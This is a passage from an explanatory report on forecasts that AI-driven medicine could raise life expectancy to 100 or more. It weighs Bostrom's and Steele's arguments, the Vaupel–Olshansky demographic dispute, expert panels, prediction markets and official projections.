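The science writer Andrew Steele put forward a milder version in November 2026. He argues that people alive now need only live until the next advance, which may keep them alive until the one after that, so they do not need a single breakthrough that stops ageing. If the next advance is ten years away, a 50-year-old in the example population has a 97% chance of living to see it, a 70-year-old 79% and an 85-year-old 35%.

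Whether people who reach the next advance go on to live very long lives depends on how much each advance adds. If one arrives every ten years and adds three years of life, people still age by a net seven years each decade. To keep up indefinitely, an advance that arrives after ten years has to add ten years. Steele's version therefore makes the timing easier and is a good reason for people to look after their health, but escape velocity still requires the same average pace of progress.

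### What Bostrom's 1,400 years are for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses by far the largest figure in this debate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years. He assumes this figure rather than forecasting it for a particular date. He uses it to ask how great a risk of human extinction would be worth taking to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if its development goes well. If the probability that superintelligence kills everyone is x, developing it raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%. He also considers a gain of only 20 years, in case ageing turns out to be untreatable, which lowers the limit to 33%. His argument counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he has said in reply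 to a reader that he would not endorse this view all things considered.

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. But he does not try to show that rejuvenation is biologically possible, and refers readers to earlier work for that, including his own 2014 book and Amodei's essay. His paper is therefore useful for working out what follows if such medicine arrives, but it is not independent evidence that it will.

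He is also more cautious than Amodei about the years just before superintelligence. He writes that AI systems slightly below that level might produce medical breakthroughs, but that these are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then time to reach people around the world.

### The premises behind the forecasts

Apart from the arrival of powerful AI itself, the forecasts of very long lives depend on four premises:

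1. Medicine can slow or reverse ageing in people. Amodei supports this with drugs that work in rats and with long-lived animals. He also says there is no guarantee that escape velocity is biologically possible.
2. A shortage of intelligence is what mainly holds biology back. If slow experiments, poor data or the sheer complexity of the body matter more, millions of brilliant virtual biologists would spend much of their time waiting for results. Amodei accepts that all of these limit progress at first, but expects AI to find ways around them, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.
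3. Researchers can test treatments much faster than they do now. This is easiest for drugs with large, quick effects and hardest for drugs against ageing, which is why Amodei puts so much weight on biological markers.
4. The treatments reach most people. Amodei is fairly confident about rich countries, where people generally do get new medicines once they exist. For the poorest countries, he guesses that about half of the health benefits could arrive within 5 to 10 years. He also worries that some people will refuse treatment, as some refuse vaccines.

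Not every forecast needs all four. A few people could live to 150 even if the treatments were too expensive for anyone else, but a national average above 100 requires most of the population to benefit. An average of 100 might be possible without slowing ageing if AI delivered a full century of ordinary progress and death rates fell as fast among people in their nineties as among the middle-aged. So far, they have fallen more slowly among the oldest. If that continued, the average would stay below about 97 however quickly AI cured the diseases of middle age, and reaching 100 would require treating ageing.

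## The demographers' dispute: a steady rise or fading gains

Demographers were arguing about whether average life expectancy could reach 100 long before anyone expected AI to bring it about. James Vaupel, the founding director of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Germany, thought life expectancy had risen so steadily for so long that the best guess was that it would keep rising at the same rate. S. Jay Olshansky, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, thinks the gains have to shrink as long as doctors treat one disease at a time and don't treat ageing itself.

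### A straight line since 1840

In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) tracked the highest female life expectancy in any country for each year since 1840, a record that demographers call best-practice life expectancy. It rose in an almost perfectly straight line, by 0.243 years per calendar year, or about 2.5 years per decade. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it in 2002, at almost 85. The men's record also rose in a straight line, by 0.222 years per year.

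Following the record filters out setbacks in individual countries. Danes, for example, were among the longest-lived people in the world in the 1950s, but their life expectancy began to stagnate around 1980, largely because of smoking. By the early 2000s, Danish women had the lowest life expectancy of women in 20 rich countries. In other countries, life expectancy rose unusually fast while they caught up, then slowed. Oeppen and Vaupel argued that such national histories had misled people into seeing a general levelling-off.

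The straightness of the line is surprising because the source of the gains changed completely. In 2009 the epidemiologist Kaare Christensen and colleagues, Vaupel among them, calculated how much each age group had contributed to the rise in the women's record:

| Age group | 1850–1900 | 1925–1950 | 1950–1975 | 1990–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 62% | 31% | 30% | 6% |
| 15–49 | 29% | 38% | 18% | 5% |
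| 50–64 | 5% | 19% | 16% | 11% |
| 65–79 | 3% | 13% | 28% | 37% |
| 80 and over | 0% | 0% | 8% | 42% |

Whenever one source of gains in life expectancy faded, another replaced it. Oeppen and Vaupel concluded that falling death rates were "a regular stream of continuing progress" rather than a series of one-off revolutions.

In the worked example, a rise of 0.25 years per year requires death rates to fall by about 2.5% a year at every age. Death rates among the old were falling about that fast in the late twentieth century. *Biodemographic Trajectories of Longevity* (Vaupel and colleagues, 1998) found that since the early 1970s, death rates had fallen by about 3% a year for Japanese women in their eighties and 2% for those in their nineties. In 1950, a 65-year-old Japanese woman had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 100. Half a century later, the chance was 1 in 20. If death rates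 can keep falling by the same percentage each year, life expectancy can keep rising at a steady pace.

Oeppen and Vaupel called a continuation of the linear trend "one reasonable scenario". Record life expectancy for women would then reach 100 in the early 2060s, about six decades after they wrote.

### The broken ceilings

Their other argument was that experts had repeatedly announced limits to life expectancy and been wrong. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate each age group could possibly reach and calculated from these a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. American life expectancy was then about 57. Dublin had no figures for New Zealand, where the life expectancy of non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 years in 1921.

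Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* plots the later ceilings against the record life expectancy, which passed them, on average, within five years of their publication. Official forecasts were also too low. In 1997 the Japanese government forecast a life expectancy of 82.95 years for both sexes combined in 2050, but the average was already about 84.3 in 2025.

The broken ceilings are good evidence that experts underestimate progress, but they don't show that no ceiling exists. Oeppen himself told the Los Angeles Times (*We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*) that there must be a limit somewhere, but "we're nowhere near it". Some of the more recent limits had not been exceeded by 2002. The line has since been a poor forecast, putting the women's record close to 91 in 2025, when Japanese women's life expectancy was 87.33.

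### Will most of today's children reach 100?

Christensen and colleagues used the trend to make a much-cited forecast that most babies born since 2000 in countries such as France, Japan and the United States would live to 100 if progress continued at the same pace through the twenty-first century. They kept death rates below age 50 at their 2006 level and let those above 50 fall just fast enough to add 0.2 years to period life expectancy each year. Under these assumptions, half of the Japanese children born in 2007 would still be alive at 107, half of the Americans at 104 and half of the Danes at 101.

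The forecast assumes that life expectancy will keep rising at its past pace, even without a new kind of medicine. Children born in 2007 turn 100 in 2107, so the gains would have to continue into the next century. So far, they have fallen short of that pace. Japanese women gained about 1.3 years between 2007 and 2025, a little over a third of what the forecast assumes, though the pandemic accounts for part of the shortfall.

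Later work by demographers has been more cautious. Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues, in *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, answered yes, but probably only in the longest-lived regions of the world. Vaupel died in 2022, but his three co-authors on the 2009 forecast returned to the subject in Callaway, Strozza and colleagues (2025), *Ageing populations*. They found that gains in rich countries had slowed, especially among the oldest people, which they had seen no sign of in 2009.

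The mood among demographers has changed too. In *Progress Stalled*, an article from the Population Reference Bureau, a demographer who trained in the early 2000s recalls that progress "felt unstoppable" then.

### Why Olshansky expects gains to fade

Olshansky came to the opposite view in the late 1980s. He explained how in a webinar held by the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR) after his 2024 paper came out. Dublin and others had guessed how low death rates could go, whereas Olshansky asked how low they would have to go for life expectancy to reach a given figure. The answer surprised him and his colleagues so much that they repeated the analysis several times.

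They concluded in a 1990 *Science* paper that life expectancy was "highly unlikely" to exceed 85. Olshansky breaks that down into about 88 for women and 82 for men. At a life expectancy of 85, roughly 80% of people die between 65 and 95, 6% die earlier and 14% later.

The argument holds even if medicine keeps advancing, because saving a life adds less time the older the person is. Gains in life expectancy therefore shrink as more people survive into their eighties and nineties, which is why Olshansky describes the slowdown as a product of success.

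Economist Andrew Scott, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on competing risks, compared life expectancy to a telescope with five segments of 20 years each. In the past, gains came from extending every segment. In rich countries the first three are now almost fully extended, so nearly all further gains have to come from the last two. This fits the table of age groups above, where the main source of gains moved steadily up the age range until people over 80 contributed the largest share, and no older group remains to take over from them.

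Oeppen and Vaupel listed the 1990 paper among the supposed limits on life expectancy that had been exceeded, while Olshansky counts it as a prediction that came true. Each is partly right. The paper also said that people aged 50 would not live more than 35 further years on average unless scientists found a way to control ageing, and Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. But Olshansky's figure of 85 at birth is for both sexes together, and Japan as a whole was still slightly below it in 2025. Hong Kong, at about 86, is above it, and Swedish men have passed his figure of 82 for men. The limit of 85 is starting to be exceeded, but the 1990 paper's forecast that progress would slow has been more accurate than the straight-line forecast.

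### What the 2024 paper found

In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues published a larger test in *Nature Aging*, the source of the 9.5% and 20.3% cuts in death rates per added year. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain, plus the United States and Hong Kong.

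Olshansky and his colleagues defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of at least 0.3 years per calendar year, roughly what rich countries achieved in the twentieth century. Progress had slowed in almost every population, and in the United States it had nearly stopped even before the pandemic. The exceptions were South Korea and Hong Kong, and Olshansky thinks this is because their big gains came late. The paper concluded that no rich country had seen radical life extension since the late twentieth century.

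The researchers also calculated the chance of reaching 100. The upper bounds in the last row come from sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, a German summary of the paper:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Average of the populations studied | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Hong Kong | 12.8% | 4.4% |
| The paper's upper bound | 15% | 5% |

The first three rows almost certainly contain period figures, although news reports presented them as the prospects of children born in 2019. The American figures are nearly identical to the 3.0% and 1.2% that follow from 2024 death rates. The figures in these rows therefore cannot be compared directly with Christensen's forecast, which allows for future progress.

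The forecast upper bounds on survival to 100, 15% for women and 5% for men, look too low. In Hong Kong, women would pass their bound if death rates fell by only 8% at every age, and men would pass theirs after a 4% fall. At a decline of 1% a year, that would take about eight years for women and four for men. The British government had already projected that 26.4% of women born in 1991 would reach 100. Scott agrees with Olshansky that living to 100 will remain the exception, but thinks the share could be as high as 25%.

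The test for radical life extension requires life expectancy to rise by 0.3 years per year, but Oeppen and Vaupel's line rises by only 0.243. A country could therefore fail the test every year and still follow their line to a life expectancy of 100. The evidence against Vaupel is the slowdown in gains rather than the failed test.

### Has the record itself slowed?

Patricio and Baudisch (2026), in *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity*, dispute even the slowdown, at least in record life expectancy. They modelled the yearly change in women's record life expectancy since 1836 rather than its level, and allowed the average gain and the size of the swings around it to change at different dates.

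The size of the swings in yearly gains changed several times. The swings were large in the nineteenth century, peaked around the First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic, and have been smallest in recent decades. The average gain, about 0.184 years per year, showed no sign of having changed. Patricio and Baudisch argue that runs of very good years in turbulent times pushed record life expectancy well above its underlying path, and that the curve only looks flatter now because every year's gain is close to the average.

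They also studied the six countries that have held the record for long periods. In five, the average gain never changed, but in Japan it fell from 0.37 years to 0.184 in the late 1980s, just as Japanese women took the lead. This fits Oeppen and Vaupel's idea that a country's gains slow once it has caught up. It may also explain some of the slowdown Olshansky found, but only Japan and Sweden appear in both studies.

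The result is weaker than it seems. The women's record rose by about 42 years between 1840 and 2025, but at 0.184 years per year it would have risen by only 34. In the model, the other eight years or so are due to chance. They could also reflect somewhat faster progress in the past, and the early figures vary too much to tell the two explanations apart.

The model's starting assumptions also favoured a constant average, implying a chance of about 88% that it never changed. Almost two centuries of data raised this only to about 93%. The data were far more informative about the swings, raising the chance of at least one change in them from about 69% to 99.9%. The paper shows that a bend in the record is poor proof of a slowdown, but it gives little reason to rule one out. Patricio and Baudisch write that their result cannot be used to dismiss a slowdown in particular countries or age groups,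 and that it doesn't exclude future limits.

Even if life expectancy kept rising without interruption, it would take a long time to reach 100. The next table starts from Japan's 2025 figures and assumes that men gain as fast as women. The last pace in the table, one year per decade, is Scott's estimate for rich countries now.

| Yearly gain | Japanese women reach 100 | Women and men together reach 100 |
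|---|---|---|
| 0.3 years (Olshansky's test) | 2067 | 2077 |
| 0.243 years (the straight line) | 2077 | 2089 |
| 0.184 years (constant average) | 2094 | 2110 |
| 0.1 years (recent pace) | 2152 | 2182 |

Life expectancy for Japanese women would have to rise by almost 1.3 years per year to reach 100 within a decade, about five times the pace of the straight-line trend. Vaupel's side therefore does not support forecasts of 100 that soon, although it makes an average of 100 this century look quite possible.

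### What could keep the rise going

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, accept that gains in life expectancy have slowed, but note that it is still rising in leading regions of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland. They also point out that in the 1960s many experts thought progress was nearly exhausted because infectious diseases had almost disappeared, but then deaths from heart disease began to fall. They think advances against cancer and dementia could bring the next unexpected gains.

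Another surprise would have to be large to keep life expectancy rising in a straight line. Curing cancer completely would add about three years, enough to maintain that pace for about 12 years. Raising Japanese women's life expectancy to 100 would take gains equal to about four such cures. The main weakness in the argument from past surprises is that few of the remaining deaths shorten lives by decades, as infant deaths did.

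Most other critics of the 2024 paper accept its data and object to its title, *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey agrees that life expectancy will rise by at most another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing. But he says it gives no basis for calling such breakthroughs implausible. Mark Hamalainen of the Longevity Biotech Fellowship argues that the paper shows only what the present approach to medicine can achieve.

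They are right that death rates from 1990 to 2019 are not evidence about drugs that did not yet exist, but the paper makes the same qualification. It calls radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing, and says its limits "are not brick walls for longevity". Its last part argues for research into slowing ageing. A gerotherapeutic that raised life expectancy by decades would meet Olshansky's condition, so it would not refute his argument.

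Olshansky goes further in an interview for Gizmodo's *Will the Average Human Life Expectancy Ever Reach 100?*, saying with confidence that no country's life expectancy can reach 100 this century. He argues that even gerotherapeutics would not be enough in time, because death rates at all ages would have to fall by over 80%, and the drugs would take years to develop and test and might not reach everyone. He adds that nobody could quickly prove that a drug had such an effect.

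The last of these is a reason to distrust early claims, but it doesn't show that death rates can't fall. The others are about speed and matter a great deal, but the trend in death rates can't settle them. Olshansky also accepts that an average of 100 is possible in theory, since evolution did not program people to die at a particular age. He compares it to running a mile in one minute, which no law of evolution forbids but human bodies are not built to do. Ottsjo, in *Here we go again*, a newsletter critical of the 2024 paper, calls the comparison a non sequitur.

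The geneticist Nir Barzilai, who has studied more than 500 healthy people aged 95 to 112, takes a middle position in the same article. He thinks there is a natural limit at around 115 years and expects nobody to live past it in his lifetime. But most people die decades before that age, and he hopes drugs that copy the effects of centenarians' genes could give people some of those years.

Vaupel thought that people were reaching old age in better health, so that the same rise in death rates began later. This view does not require slower ageing, and it would fit the evidence that the rate of ageing, in the Gompertz sense of how fast death rates rise with age, has barely changed. A drug that gave 80-year-olds the health of today's 70-year-olds would continue this pattern, and Olshansky would call it a success against ageing. The two demographers disagree about whether ordinary medicine, without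 such a drug, can keep postponing death at the old pace.

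## What forecasting panels, markets and official projections expect

Several groups, including a panel of AI experts, users of forecasting websites and the official bodies that plan for ageing populations, have published forecasts that fall between Amodei's 150 and Olshansky's "no country this century".

### An expert panel: 85 or 95 by 2100

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests, and members of the public answer the same questions. In the tenth round, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, panellists forecast US life expectancy in 2100 for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The median expert forecast 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid, compared with 79 now (Forecasting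 Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

Even in the slow scenario, as worded in 2025, AI is a capable assistant by the end of 2030, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. The rapid scenario is close to some AI company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI before 2030.

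Even the forecast for rapid AI is modest by historical standards. US life expectancy rose about 13 years in the 77 years to 2023, and the median expert expects rapid AI to add 16 in the next 76. By the rule that each extra year requires a 9.5% cut in death rates, adding 16 years requires death rates about 80% lower than today's, or a fall of roughly 2% a year until 2100, which is about the pace of ordinary medical progress in its better periods. The median expert therefore expects rapid AI to sustain that pace for the rest of the century, whereas Amodei expects it to deliver a century's worth of progress in a decade.

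Life expectancy could reach 95 without any drug that slows ageing. That is just below the ceiling of about 97 that would apply if death rates among people in their late nineties never fell.

The slow scenario describes AI only up to 2030, which leaves 70 years in which AI could still become very powerful. In the eighth round, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. If AGI does arrive, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). So the typical expert thinks AGI will probably exist for decades before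 2100, but still doesn't expect US life expectancy to reach 100 by then.

In their written reasons, many panellists thought the gains would go mostly to people with higher incomes, which would hold the national average down. Optimists expected AI to tackle the main causes of death in ways that most Americans could afford. Others argued that the United States could raise its life expectancy without new medicine by catching up with places such as Monaco and San Marino.

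Panellists were similarly doubtful about new treatments for tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and the median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. But many panellists wrote that the obstacles are poverty and weak health systems, and some thought AI would save more lives by making poor countries richer than by discovering drugs.

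The forecasters know a great deal about AI or forecasting, but the panel does not recruit specialists in ageing. Its figures are therefore better evidence of how far AI experts trust AI to change medicine than of whether ageing can be slowed. The medians also do not show how much the experts disagree. In the panel's first rounds, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

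### Does the flaw in the scenario question matter?

The panel's 2025 report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard noticed that the survey had instead asked panellists to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" when asked in 2030.

The pseudonymous writer titotal showed why the difference matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time when it happens, and to choose "rapid" by mistake 20% of the time when progress is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%, much higher than the expert's 23%. Estimating a percentage of votes adds a further complication. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

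The institute corrected the report. It defended the question, arguing that votes can be counted in 2030 to score the panel's accuracy, whereas people may still disagree then about which scenario came true.

The flaw hardly affects the life expectancy forecasts, because panellists assumed a given level of AI progress and did not have to estimate how likely it was. It matters only when combining the forecasts into a single figure. If the 23% is treated as a probability, and moderate progress would give about 90 years, the combined forecast for 2100 is between 87 and 91 years, depending on how the other 77% is split between slow and moderate progress.

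Bouchard's main objection, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), is more relevant. Bouchard argues that the wording of the scenarios may have skewed the answers, because even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, especially in robotics, and puts the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. If that is right, the panel has no forecast for the most likely future, and 85 may be too high for it. But forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress since then. Superforecasters and the public did so the most and AI experts somewhat less, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Household robots are now the main reason to doubt the slow scenario.

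### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast and build up a record of accuracy. Its question *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019) is about when a country will first average 100 years, women and men combined. In early 2025 the median forecast was 2060, meaning that the 103 forecasters together thought it as likely to happen before that year as after. They gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2045 and a 31% chance that it would happen after 2075, if ever. When there were 104 forecasters, the median was 2062.

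For Japan to reach a life expectancy of 100 by 2060, its life expectancy would have to rise by 0.45 years per year, well above Olshansky's threshold for radical life extension. Death rates would have to fall by more than 4% every year for 35 years, almost as much as they fell in America's exceptional rebound in 2025.

Metaculus forecasters expect escape velocity even sooner. On Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021), where escape velocity means a sustained gain in life expectancy of a year per year, the median forecast was September 2050 in September 2025, with 140 forecasters, and May 2054 a month later, with 142. A median that moves almost four years in a month is a weak basis for a precise date, and the range of forecasts is also very wide. In early 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of escape velocity by 2037, a 25% chance that it would come after 2151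 and a 16% chance that it would not come before 2500.

The site's forecasts are not always consistent. Its median date for when lifespans will rise by more than 0.75 years per year was 2062, eight years later than its median for the harder target of a full year per year. The two questions may define lifespan differently, and they had different forecasters, with only 72 on the easier one.

Forecasts on other questions show how much of this optimism depends on AI. Forecasters gave a 92% chance that superintelligence would come before longevity escape velocity, if either arrives by 2300. The Metaculus forecast for *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension treatment?* (2024) rose from 35% in January 2025, with 49 forecasters, to 65% in November, with 88. The rise could reflect forecasters changing their minds or more hopeful forecasters joining.

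Metaculus forecasters also gave a 58% chance that medicine for healthy adults will add at least 25 years to average lifespans by 2067 (*By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend*, 2020). Expectations for the near future are much lower, with seventeen forecasters giving a 17% chance that, before 2032, an approved American treatment would reverse biological age by ten years.

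The question with the most forecasters is Metaculus' *Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?* In July 2026 it had about 1,600 forecasters and a forecast of 25%, down from 29% in January 2025, when typical answers ranged from 10% to 60%. The question is about maximum lifespan, so one person reaching 150 would be enough for it to resolve yes.

This answer is hard to reconcile with a median of 2054 for escape velocity. Someone born in 2000 would be 54 then, and if the gains lasted, many people that age would live for centuries. At least one of them would almost certainly reach 150, so a crowd that expected escape velocity by 2054 should put the probability well over 25%. Fears that a catastrophe will kill everyone first could explain part of the gap. More likely, the two questions drew different crowds, and the 142 people who chose to forecast escape velocity are keener on the idea than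 the 1,600 who answered the more popular question.

Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, gives higher odds still. A copy of its market on the same question, *Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?*, stood at 48% in March 2026, with 88 traders. A looser version, *Will anybody born before 2000 live to be 150?*, stood at 58% in May, but it would count time spent as an uploaded mind as well as biological life. Neither figure deserves much weight, because traders may have to wait until 2150 to find out whether they won, and so have little reason to correct odds they think are wrong.

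### Official projections

Official forecasters expect far less, mainly because of how their models work. Live Science's *Why Life Expectancy in 2040 Could Be Lower Than It Is Today* describes an earlier forecast from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, the American research centre that coordinates the Global Burden of Disease study. The forecast put US life expectancy at 79.8 years in 2040, up only 1.1 years from 2016. The model projects likely changes in 79 influences on health, such as smoking, body weight and clean water, and their effect on deaths from each disease.

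The institute tested the method by fitting it to data from 1990 to 2006 and comparing its forecasts with what happened from 2007 to 2016. This test measures how well the model extends a trend, but not how well it would predict the effects of a kind of treatment that didn't exist in either period. Even the "better health" scenario assumes only that each influence on health improves at a rate near the top of those seen in the past.

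A newer forecast, *Burden of disease scenarios by state in the USA, 2022–50*, covers 359 causes of disease and injury. It projects that women's life expectancy will hardly rise after 2023 in many states, including Oklahoma, Utah and Wisconsin, and that the health burden of drug use will grow considerably. Forecasts for birth cohorts also extend past trends. *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely*, from the La Follette School of Public Affairs, reports that no generation born after 1939 will live to 100 on average under any of six such methods.

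Some forecasters treat the United Nations' projections, which run to 2100, as a minimum. In 2022 Metaculus asked about 20 of its most accurate forecasters to predict average life expectancy in the G7 countries in 2122. Several took the UN figure for 2100 and added at least 10 years, and in some cases 25, because they thought longevity escape velocity was possible by then. The old straight-line trend would add about five years between 2100 and 2122, so the rest of the increase is a guess about new technology. Metaculus says its forecasts are usually bolder than official ones because its users consider abrupt technological change, which official sources often leave out.

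Some specialists want official methods to change. Shang, in a 2025 essay for the Society of Actuaries, points out that actuaries have relied on historical trends and gradual improvement, which AI-driven medicine could interrupt. *Aging in America in the Twenty-First Century* had already projected US life expectancy on the assumption that new medicine would either delay the main fatal diseases or slow ageing itself, and concluded that government forecasts might be too low. Forecasters have to assume the effect of such treatments, because there is no data on treatments that don't exist yet. Official projections leave them out, which is reasonable for pension planning but means that the projections aren't evidence that the treatments will fail.

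### Why the answers differ

The forecasts cover different places and dates, but they can be compared by the yearly gain each implies. The table also includes two past periods. The first comes from PRB, which notes that US life expectancy was already 78.7 years in 2010.

| Forecast or past period | Years gained per calendar year |
|---|---|
| United States, 2010 to 2024 (actual) | 0.02 |
| United States, 2016 to 2040 (Live Science) | 0.05 |
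| United States to 2100, slow AI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.08 |
| United States, 1946 to 2023 (actual) | 0.17 |
| United States to 2100, rapid AI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.21 |
| Japan, if it reaches 100 in 2060 (Metaculus) | 0.45 |

Part of the difference between the last two rows comes from the choice of country. The Metaculus question is about whichever country reaches 100 first, and Japan is already about five years ahead of the United States. If rapid AI took the American average to 95 in 2100 and Japan kept its lead, Japan would reach 100 around 2100, which is still 40 years later than the Metaculus median.

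This gap is more surprising because the panel's forecast of 95 assumes rapid AI progress by 2030, while the Metaculus median also has to allow for futures in which AI disappoints, so it should be more cautious. Metaculus forecasters must therefore expect much more from advanced AI once it exists, as the 65% chance they give to radical life extension within five years of AGI also suggests. Self-selection probably explains some of this. The institute invites its experts and gives them a set list of questions, whereas Metaculus users choose questions that interest them, and those who choose escape velocity are likely to believe in it already.

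If the panel's members are still underestimating AI, they should put more weight on the rapid scenario, which would move their forecast from 85 towards 95. To get to 100, they would also have to believe either that AI will find a way to slow ageing or that death rates will fall much faster than 2% a year for decades.

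## Whether gains have slowed and whether there is a maximum age

For life expectancy to reach 100 this century, death rates would have to keep falling fast for decades, especially among the old. That might not happen, because the decline could already be slowing or human biology could set a maximum age that ordinary medicine cannot raise.

### Smaller gains for people now alive

Andrade and colleagues used data from 23 rich countries to check whether gains in cohort life expectancy, the average lifespan of people born in the same year, have slowed. In the leading country, it rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that pace had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

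The researchers forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000, most of whom are still alive, by extending past trends with six methods. The best known, the Lee–Carter method, measures how fast the death rate at each age has fallen and assumes that each age will keep its share of the improvement. All six gave smaller gains, between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, so no cohort reaches an average lifespan of 100 under any of them.

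Forecasts of this kind have often been too low, so the researchers tested theirs on the past. They forecast the life expectancy of people born between 1919 and 1938 as if they did not know how long those people had lived, then compared the results with the real figures. The United Nations forecast was not available for those years. To show whether forecast error could explain the gap, the table compares the average error in this test with how far each method's forecast for the 1939–1958 cohorts falls below the old straight line.

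| Method | Gain per birth year, 1939–2000 | Average miss in the test (years) | Gap below the straight line (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-splines | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2.75 |
| C-STAD | 0.28 | 0.92 | 2.98 |
| Lee–Carter | 0.27 | 2.37 | 3.01 |
| Compositional data analysis | 0.24 | 2.06 | 2.85 |
| United Nations | 0.23 | – | 4.31 |
| Linear Lee–Carter | 0.22 | 1.53 | 3.62 |

Forecasting error alone could explain the slowdown if a method's typical error were as large as its gap. The Lee–Carter method comes close, with a typical error equal to 79% of its gap. For CP-splines, the most accurate method tested, the figure is 13%.

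Clark (2026) ran a larger test in *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space*, with forecasts up to 50 years ahead. Lee–Carter forecasts were 3.2 years too low on average, partly because progress has moved to older ages while the method holds the old pattern fixed. But Clark's rebuilt version of the United Nations method was 3.3 years too high, and the UN forecast is one of the lowest in the table. So the slowdown may well be milder than some of these methods suggest, but it is probably real.

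Much of the slowdown has also happened already. In the Swiss figures, children under five account for 54% of the drop in the gain per birth year, everyone up to 20 for 70%, and people over 60 for only 5%. Everyone in the study had already reached 20, so deaths before that age were recorded rather than forecast.

Andrade and colleagues then assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast at every age. This raised the Swiss gain from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the earlier 0.52. People over 60 would contribute 0.21 of the 0.32 years, almost double their contribution in the earlier cohorts. To restore the old pace, they would have to contribute about 0.40 years, nearly four times as much as in the earlier cohorts.

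Regaining the old pace would be harder than reaching an average of 100, though. A rough calculation from the study's figures gives a cohort average of 93 to 98 for women born in 2000 in the leading country. If death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, that average would probably rise to about 100, but those women would not turn 100 until 2100. Period life expectancy for women there would reach 100 earlier, perhaps around 2090, because death rates at most ages would by then be lower than when this cohort was those ages.

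### Where Europe slowed and where it did not

Bonnet and colleagues, in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied period life expectancy from 1992 to 2019 in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries, home to about 400 million people. They ranked the regions each year and compared the top tenth with the rest. The figures are days of life expectancy gained per calendar year.

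| Regions | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single region | 64 | 96 | 56 | 48 |
| Top tenth | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| All regions | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

By 2018–19 the average gain had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women, roughly half the pace of the 1990s. Gains slowed most in the regions with the lowest life expectancy, which had been catching up fastest. Bonnet and colleagues interpret the steadier gains in the longest-lived regions as a sign that life expectancy has not reached its limits.

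That is fair for men. For women, gains in the top tenth of regions also slowed, by about a quarter, and 44 days a year is half the historical pace of record life expectancy. At that rate, adding 12 years takes a century. The regions in the top tenth also change. Those that led in 1992 slowed down, and others overtook them. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd place for men in 2005 to first in 2019. A rich district can climb the ranking partly because healthy, well-paid people move in, even if they live no longer than they would have elsewhere.

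The slowdown was concentrated between the ages of 55 and 74. Women's chance of dying in that age range fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s and by 0.7% a year in the 2010s. For men the decline slowed from 2.0% to 1.2% a year. In parts of Germany the risk had begun to rise by 2019. Bonnet and colleagues link this rise to smoking among women in the west and, among men in the east, to the lasting effects of the upheaval after reunification.

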